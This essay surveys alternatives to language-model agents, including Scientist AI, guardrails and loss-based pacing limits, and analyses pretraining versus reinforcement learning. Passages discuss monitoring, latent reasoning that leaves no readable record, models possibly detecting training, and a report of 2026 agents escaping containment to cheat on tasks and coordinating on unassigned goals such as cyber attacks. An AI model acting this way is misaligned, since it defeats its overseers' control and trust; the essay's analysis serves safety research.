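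In Sutton's OaK design, an agent keeps inventing subproblems for itself, learns skills that solve them, and plans with those skills. This requires networks that can keep learning indefinitely, which is hard to achieve. In a 2024 paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of small image tasks. In one test, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler model achieves. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely solved the problem. This is progress on one component of OaK, but the design as a whole is still a plan.

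### Byrnes's brain-like agents

Byrnes made his forecast in two 2025 essays, *Foom & Doom*. He divides the brain into a large part, mainly the cortex, that learns almost everything during a person's life, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that is mostly fixed by genes and supplies drives such as hunger and pain. In AI terms, this is model-based reinforcement learning. A world model makes predictions, an actor proposes thoughts and plans, a critic estimates how well they will turn out, and the innate part supplies the reward.

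In the standard mathematics of such systems, learning depends on the difference between what the critic expected and what it expects a moment later:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

V is the critic's estimate, r is the reward and γ discounts the future slightly. Suppose a person is working at a desk, which the critic values at 2, and then thinks of going out to lunch, which it values at 5. With no reward yet and γ at 0.9, δ is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Because δ is positive, that kind of thought becomes more likely, even though the person hasn't eaten yet. Byrnes emphasizes that rewards shape what people think as well as what they do.

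Byrnes has two main reasons for doubting that language models work like the brain. First, a language model turns predictions straight into behaviour, since it writes what it expects would come next, whereas a person can predict that a friend is about to sneeze without sneezing. Second, humans invented language, mathematics and industry with no one to imitate, so the brain's algorithm must allow for that. He doubts that language models left to themselves could do the same.

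These agents would be goal-directed by design, because they choose plans by how highly the critic rates the predicted results. But their goals would be harder to identify than those in LeCun's design, because the critic learns what to value from experience, and what it learns may not match the reward.

Byrnes has no working system, and nobody has shown that they know the algorithm. The closest existing programs are narrow. DreamerV3, for example, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. The brain's existence proves that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that the algorithm will be easy to find, or that it will be found before language models reach the same abilities by a less elegant route.

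### Which complaints have survived 2026?

Among the objections to language models, recent results most clearly contradict the claim that a system trained on human text can't discover anything new. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, an internal Claude model found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, as Anthropic describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. AI discoveries also don't come only from brute force. Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample that another AI model produced.

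Silver and Sutton can fairly reply that a computer can check answers in mathematics, so a model can learn from its own attempts. Anthropic's models do learn such skills through reinforcement learning. The proofs are therefore evidence against the claim that text is a dead end and for the claim that experience matters. They also count against half of Sutton's point about goals, because a model does learn from the consequences of its actions during reward training, although its parameters stay fixed once people are using it.

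The proofs are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view, because they are the kind of original work he thought language models could not do, at least not for long stretches without help. He could still argue that the models had centuries of human mathematics to build on and a clear question to answer, and that founding a new field is different, but this claim is narrower than his original one.

The complaint about **data efficiency** is still valid. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Nvidia pretrained its largest Nemotron model on 20 trillion tokens, well over 100,000 times as much. LeCun answers that children make up the difference by watching. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a young child has learned more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot has from all online text. He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been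 awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn to reason about objects.

Like language models, the proposed alternatives need far more experience than people do to learn. V-JEPA 2 watched more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and still often failed to pick up a box. AlphaZero needed far more games of chess than a person could play in a lifetime.

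**Continual learning** means continuing to learn from new experience without losing old skills. Training a language model further on each new job doesn't work well, because the same parameters store many different skills, and changing them for one job can damage others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Dohare and Sutton found a separate problem, in which the network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Cost is also an obstacle, since a company can serve millions of customers cheaply with one set of parameters but not with a different set for each.

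Developers work around this by storing long-term memory outside the network. Agents keep files and write summaries, and their contexts can now hold a million tokens. Employees keep notes too, but after a few months they know what the boss dislikes without looking it up. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the start-up Pathway, argues that context and add-on memory are bottlenecks that call for a new architecture. She has a commercial interest in this claim because Pathway is selling such an architecture, but today's agents do lack this kind of learning.

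Fixed parameters have limited agents less than many people expected. Agents with fixed parameters now finish tasks that take a person a working week, and they meet professional standards on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The notes they keep seem to be good enough for a week's work. It is still unclear whether notes would be enough for a year in the same job, where a design that learned on the job would have its best chance.

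Critics make two complaints about language models' **physical understanding**. The first is about reasoning. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a model trained on taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, which suggests that it had learned typical directions without a reliable map. That was a small model trained for one purpose. Claude Fable 5.2 has since designed working electronic devices, so language models can reason about some physical systems.

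The second complaint is about movement. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University points out in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. The same is still largely true of robots of every design. RoboJEPA and the language-based systems both succeed less than half the time on some tasks, which is too unreliable to be much use in a kitchen. If a different design wins somewhere first, robotics is the most likely place, because text is least useful there and nobody has a large lead.

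### Reasoning without words

A smaller departure from the present design is already possible. Reasoning models normally think by writing. At each step the model computes a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, then picks one token and feeds that token back in. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so most of what was in the hidden state doesn't get passed on directly. In latent reasoning, the model skips the token and continues from the hidden state itself:

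$$\text{written: } h_t\rightarrow x_{t+1}\rightarrow e(x_{t+1})\qquad\qquad \text{latent: } h_t\rightarrow h_t \text{ as the next input}$$

Here h_t is the hidden state, x_{t+1} is the chosen token and e turns a token back into numbers.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions, replacing the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97% on logic puzzles that required planning, with far fewer steps, but fell from 42.9% to 34.1% on school mathematics. One explanation for the gain is that a hidden state can hold several options at once, whereas writing a step commits the model to one. Other researchers run the same layers repeatedly before each token, which lets the model do more computation without writing anything. Stamirowska also favours latent reasoning, arguing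 that putting every thought into words is inefficient.

With this change, models would no longer leave a readable record of their work, which would affect the people who monitor them. The change doesn't by itself make a model more goal-directed. Coconut also started with a model trained on text, and it needed written solutions to learn how to work without them.

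## The case for choosing non-agentic AI on purpose

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the dominant AI design will be partly a matter of choice. Forecasts usually assume instead that developers will build whatever works best. Bengio wants researchers and governments to back an AI that understands the world very well and has no goals in it. In an October 2026 open letter in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

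Bengio's proposed system would still be a predictor, but it would learn to predict what is true, whereas a language model learns in pretraining to predict what people would write.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the design Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. (Unlike LeCun's, this world model writes explanations, as statements about causes and effects.)

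Ideally the inference machine would average over every theory, giving more weight to theories that fit the data and are short. In standard notation:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

X is the question, Y is the answer, D is the data, T is a theory, and ℓ(T) is the number of bits needed to write T down.

In an invented example, two theories could explain how a new compound behaves in the body. Theory A has a probability of 75% and implies a 2% risk of liver damage. Theory B has a probability of 25% and implies a 50% risk. Weighting each risk by its theory's probability gives 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 50%, or 14%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 2%, the kind of overconfidence Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

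For interesting questions, there are too many theories for any computer to calculate this sum exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods they have in mind only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

### Why its designers expect no hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers counted mistakes about one class twice as heavily as other mistakes.

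They give several reasons why Scientist AI should stay on the right side of this line. It would learn from a fixed collection of data, so no answer could earn a reward by changing the world. Each well-posed question would have a single correct probability, leaving the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions.

Another reason is that the system would distinguish what people claim from what is true. If someone has written that AI will never surpass humans, the training data would record only that a person made this claim, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it is true. The system could therefore learn a lot from dishonest text without learning to be dishonest.

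Finally, a theory that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. But a good theory of the world already has to describe people pursuing goals, so adding one more goal-seeker might take few extra bits, which weakens this argument. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

The guarantee of a single correct answer also holds only for a perfectly trained system, and real training stops well short of that. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore try to bound the chance that imperfect training produces a dangerous predictor:

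$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by loss. C_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be no more than one in a billion.

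They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers. They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, their term for the condition that training never favours a predictor for the effects of its answers. In their toy example, forecasts push a number up or down. A predictor that fully met the condition could not steer the number to 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it to zero.

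C_bad is the harder of the two assumptions to believe. Random networks almost never do anything coordinated, including anything useful, and training is meant to find the rare ones that do. A network that predicts schemers well needs some model of scheming, so dangerous predictors could be unusually common among the very capable ones. Both assumptions are still conjectures, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them.

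### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components.

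Its main published result is the mathematical safety case. The rest depends on a step that turns ordinary text into labelled claims and observations, but the safety case only lists requirements for that step and includes no finished algorithm.

LawZero's *Research* also describes an experiment on existing language models of eight to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often identified the sentence with perfect accuracy, which raises the possibility that a model could detect that it is in training. This is useful safety research, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works.

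LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail, a system that checks what other AI systems propose to do and blocks anything too risky. The safety case applies the same check to the predictor's own answers. In simplified form, the guardrail withholds an answer if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ge\alpha$$

where p₁ is the predicted probability of harm if the answer goes out, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a threshold that people set. An answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 1% would score about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

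### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had proposed another way to do without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He noted that proposing designs, collecting data, training AI systems and testing them are separate jobs. Automating each of them could make AI research faster and faster without any single system that improves itself.

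Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources, delivers its output and stops. A translation service has to be excellent at languages but doesn't need long-term plans. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. Drexler accepted that people could build powerful agents from the same technology, but thought they would gain little by doing so.

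| | Scientist AI | Comprehensive AI Services |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI delivers | The probability that a statement is true, with an explanation | A finished piece of work |
| Who connects the steps | People, or separate code they can inspect | People, or a planning service with its own limited job |
| What carries over between jobs | Nothing inside the predictor | Stored results, and the services themselves |
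| Main safeguard | Training that never rewards an outcome | Limits on each job, and services that check one another |

The design in Drexler's report has held up better than its forecast. Drexler wrote before GPT-3 and expected many specialised systems, whereas a few general models now translate, write code and answer medical questions. But a company can still use a general model as a service, by giving it one job and discarding its context afterwards. The model then doesn't keep the experience an agent would build up over a long project, so somebody has to store that experience and pass it on.

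### Designing a drug

Suppose a research group wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and has a Scientist AI to help.

1. People choose the aim and decide which side effects are unacceptable.
2. The world model proposes theories of what causes the scarring.
3. A program generates 10,000 candidate molecules. The inference machine estimates how likely each one is to work and to cause harm, and the program keeps the best 50.
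4. The system ranks possible experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty.
5. Someone runs the chosen experiment.
6. The result joins the data, and the cycle begins again.

The fourth step needs only probabilities, even though it sounds like a decision an agent would make. For the compound with a 14% risk of liver damage, a test on liver cells might come out positive 90% of the time if theory B is right and 10% if theory A is. A positive result would raise the estimated risk to 38%, and a negative one would lower it to about 4%. On average, the test would provide 0.41 bits of information about which theory is right. A poorer test, with rates of 60% and 40%, would provide only 0.02 bits.

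Step 3 is the first to reintroduce action, because the program searches for the best options, much as LeCun's robot planner does. People can inspect the selection rule, and it covers only molecules. But it makes the predictor's mistakes matter more, because a program that picks the top 50 of 10,000 molecules will tend to include ones that the predictor scored too highly.

Agency re-enters more obviously at step 5. In the 2025 paper, people run or simulate the experiments, though Bengio and colleagues also accept narrow agents for jobs such as operating a drug-discovery robot, with Scientist AI as a guardrail. Others want to automate the whole cycle. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that are connected to automated laboratories and design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. Hemmadi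 (2026) reports on Primus, a commercial product whose agents run a similar cycle with digital experiments and then write the paper.

Whether the group has a long-lived agent depends on step 6. If people review each result and add it to the data, the group doesn't have one. If software feeds the result into the next question and orders the next experiment itself, the whole system pursues an aim for months, even though the predictor inside it has none.

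How much human approval slows the group down depends on how long its experiments take. If a test takes two weeks and approval takes an hour, approval adds about 0.3% to the time. If the test is a one-minute simulation, approval takes up 98% of the total time, and Branwen's economic argument for agents applies in full. Non-agentic AI is therefore fairly well suited to drug research that depends on laboratory work and poorly suited to software.

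### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor without goals can still change events if people act on what it predicts. Suppose everyone reads its forecast of whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is low, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%, but if it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Either 5% or 99% would be correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives.

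A self-consistent forecast q satisfies

$$q=P(Y\mid \text{people see the forecast } q)$$

There are two such forecasts for the bank, but for some events there are none. For example, if drivers avoid a road when they read that a jam is likely, and crowd onto it when they read that one is unlikely, any firm forecast will be wrong.

Rewarding the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts would make this worse. An event with a 99% chance is easier to predict than one with a 5% chance, so the system would score better by starting the panic. Consequence-invariance rules out that kind of reward.

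The 2025 paper's main remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but the answer may be wrong once people see it. The safety case instead uses separate code to find self-consistent forecasts and choose one by a rule that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, the code would publish 5%. If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can pick the one that comes closest.

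This answer is reasonable, but it still requires something to choose a forecast based on its consequences. The design moves that choice out of the network and into a rule that people can read.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by adding the same kind of scaffolding that developers put around language models.

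The Scientist AI proposal's technical defence is a second copy of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with the model's parameters could run it without the second copy, so the proposal also calls for laws and treaties.

Another reply is that an agent built this way might be safer than today's agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar case for language agents, but Scientist AI would avoid both reward training and the imitation of people, so the predictor should not add aims of its own. However, the safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor, and LawZero is already working on them. Bengio named safe agents as an eventual aim in *Introducing LawZero*, when the organisation began. If that work succeeds, LawZero's lasting contribution may be a safer core for agents rather than a way to avoid building them.

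### What would make these designs win?

The best commercial case for Scientist AI is probably as a guardrail, which can succeed without beating agents in the market because the companies that run agents are its customers. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and the leading systems are extremely expensive to train. The CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany is well under a third of what LeCun's company raised in its first round. In the short term, LawZero could adapt an existing language model, as the 2025 paper suggests. That would be far cheaper, but it would bring back the human-like tendencies that the full design is meant to avoid.

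Bounded predictors can attract buyers with low prices. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a "decision model" that went on sale in September 2026. It reads text but returns only probabilities, scores and choices from a list. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Its attractions are speed and cost, and the software that receives its answers can still act on them automatically.

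Better reliability would help these designs most, but there is little evidence of it. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 types. It was right 97.5% of the time when it reported complete confidence, but only 44% of the time when it reported 60% to 70% confidence. A simple correction based on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. Jev is not a Scientist AI, but the test shows that a system can output probabilities that are poorly calibrated.

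Unreliable agents could also push customers towards alternatives. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as cyber attacks. These incidents are good reasons to want a guardrail, but they have not stopped the leading companies from releasing more capable agents.

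**Lower liability** would give companies a reason to choose predictors if courts or insurers charged them less for harm from a predictor than for harm from an agent. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat a defective predictor and a defective agent alike.

Regulation could favour non-agentic designs directly. The EU's AI Act does this slightly by counting a general-purpose model's autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for placing it under stricter duties. But a model with a large enough training run normally faces the same duties whether or not it acts as an agent, so a full-scale Scientist AI would gain little. Bengio wants international treaties, according to The Korea Times. A treaty to keep AI non-agentic would have to cover scaffolding as well as models.

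## How much ability comes from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning

LawZero wants to avoid reward training, but the leading companies keep adding more of it to their language models. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much of the models' ability came from it. OpenAI and Anthropic then published figures that allow a rough estimate, during an argument about how to slow AI development.

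### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 2.1 in four years.

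Most of that fall is recent. In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. That ratio is rather uncertain because only a handful of models came out after February. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable.

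Some of the flatness could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gives those tokens add up to 900. The loss is the average per token, 0.90. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of about 0.95. A better model that uses the new tokenizer could therefore have the same loss as an older model.

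Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of AI training, suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from how it was measured. He also notes that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

### A speed limit based on loss

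Pachocki published the curve to support a proposal for developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose, since it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. Developers could also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before they start reinforcement learning (RL). According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate of improvement, the unreleased model's successors would reach that range in about two and a half to four months.

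*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with the idea that Pachocki's post names: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger, loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero, but we don't know where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's sample were 0.60, the avoidable part of the loss would have fallen from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for GPT-6.2 Astra, or by about half. If the floor were 0.70, it would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.06, or by about 70%. Without knowing the floor, we can't tell from the loss curve whether predictors still have a lot left to learn or have nearly finished.

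### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report these figures:

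| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared with an Anthropic one.)

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on that index, so the difference is close to a year of progress. Large-scale RL is the obvious explanation, since o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI put much more into pretraining GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A minimum allowed loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

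Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a model some minimum level of ability but doesn't limit how able it can become. That seems right, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates RL's share, because part of o1's advantage comes from having more time for each question. RL did teach it to use that time well.

Anthropic's curve also suggests that better prediction still improves ability. The company's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225, against 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and scored 6.9 points higher. An internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, so Anthropic was also finding gains that didn't come from lower loss.

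机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026, but the figures it prints suggest a milder turn than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025 and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026, if the unreleased models are included. The later decline is two to three times as fast, although the ratio depends a good deal on which models are chosen as the start and end points.

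### Better predictors without a matching jump in scores

METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's results on the Epoch Capabilities Index similar in size to the sevenfold acceleration in loss. If prediction were the main source of ability, an acceleration in loss that large should have produced a dramatic change in the capability scores.

METR offered a possible reason on 5 December, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, with no chance to think first, while benchmarks usually let it write at length. A model that can calculate 347 × 28 without writing out the steps is a better predictor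 than one that has to write them out, but both get full marks in an arithmetic test. This effect could hide part of a real improvement in pretraining, but it is still only a hypothesis.

The capability scores accelerated earlier, when loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by about 40% in October 2024, a few months after growth in Epoch AI's own index did.

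The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people credit the later speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. If so, RL sped up each company's progress once, and the two increases shouldn't be added together.

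This explanation is neat, but it relies on two companies and noisy scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the explanation also works only if we distinguish having a reasoning model from training one at full scale.

### Nineteen open models

Comparisons like the one between GPT-4o and o1 depend on a few chosen pairs. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, tried to estimate the general pattern using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample included every open-weight reasoning model that had both a capability score and an available base model, except one DeepSeek model that was too big for the machine used. The 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between eight billion and a trillion parameters.

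Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit

$$\text{score}=a-b\,L+c\,t$$

where L is the base model's loss, t is the release date of the finished model in years, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the quantity of interest. It is how much the score rises in a year among models whose base models predict text equally well.

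The estimate for c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

For example, if two models have the same loss but were released 18 months apart, the formula predicts that the later one will score about ten points higher. The top score among open models rose by about 20 points in that time, so the other ten or so came with better prediction.

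The simple formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov repeated the analysis with web pages and with miscellaneous text in place of code, and the result hardly changed, which is a fairly good answer to Ord's worry that testing on code distorts the result. But 19 models from a few companies is not much data, and restricting the analysis to one company changes the estimate more than replacing the code did. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may use RL quite differently.

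### Why the 52% is not all reinforcement learning

The release date in Ivanov's formula stands for everything that improved over time apart from loss. RL is only part of that, so the result doesn't show that half of ability comes from prediction and half from RL.

Developers also got better at supervised fine-tuning. Many makers of open models train them on the written reasoning of a stronger model (distillation), which can raise scores a lot without any reward. Newer models also often think for longer before they answer. Pretraining itself may account for some of the gain, because two base models with the same average loss can be good at different things. For example, one might predict football reports a little worse and proofs a little better than the other, which would raise its benchmark scores without changing its average loss.

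Even better data wouldn't let us divide a model's ability cleanly between pretraining and RL, because improving one can make the other more effective. Suppose a model scores 100, and better pretraining alone would raise that to 104, more RL alone to 108, and both together to 120. The separate gains add up to 12 points. The other eight come from the combination, so they can't be assigned to either stage alone. Cursor's experiment with different amounts of pretraining suggests that this interaction is real, since the versions with lower loss earned more reward from the same RL run.

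### Does reward teach anything new?

RL could raise scores by teaching a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers call the second effect elicitation. If RL only elicits, pretraining sets the limit on what a system can do, and even a system shaped mostly by reward would owe its abilities to text.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

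$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented test with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning nearly triples the model's success rate when it gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model does better because it sometimes finds the solution to problem B by chance, while the trained model never does.

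Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Most of the trained models' correct solutions were already fairly likely outputs of the base models, and RL had narrowed the range of solutions the models produced. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add solutions that the base model didn't have.

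One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. Answers to the American AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued later in 2025 that a solution should count only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the RL-trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts.

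The reinforcement learning (RL) runs may also have been too short. *ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many times it tried, and the biggest gains were on tasks where the original was weakest. But the original had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so the study did not test what RL can add to a pure text predictor.

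The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one matters less for long tasks than it seems. If a job has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the job about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises accuracy on each step to 99%, the model finishes 37% of the time. This looks like elicitation if you measure single steps, since the base model could already do every one of them, but like a new ability if you measure whole jobs. Customers pay for the whole job, so the improvement matters to them under either description.

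### What reinforcement learning costs

Ord has made the best-known argument that RL will be an inefficient way to improve models. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. Pretraining on 30,000 tokens at a loss of 0.761 provides up to about 33,000 bits. A 30,000-token attempt at a problem provides one bit if the model solves that problem half the time, and an average of 0.08 bits if it solves it 1% of the time. In 2025 Ord estimated that, for the same computing power, RL on long tasks yields between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining.

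The arithmetic is sound, but a bit of information about spelling and a bit about how to find a bug are not equally useful. Most of what pretraining teaches about a web page doesn't help with any given job, whereas the reward in RL concerns exactly the job the developer cares about. In 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found that RL worked as well when they adjusted only a tiny set of added parameters as when they adjusted the whole network. This fits Ord's view that RL transmits little information, but it shows that a little can be enough. The speed-up in 2024, when developers turned to RL, also supports that conclusion.

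Ord's argument is more convincing about the future. As tasks grow from minutes to weeks, each attempt takes more compute and still ends in one reward. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps, but then someone has to judge those steps.

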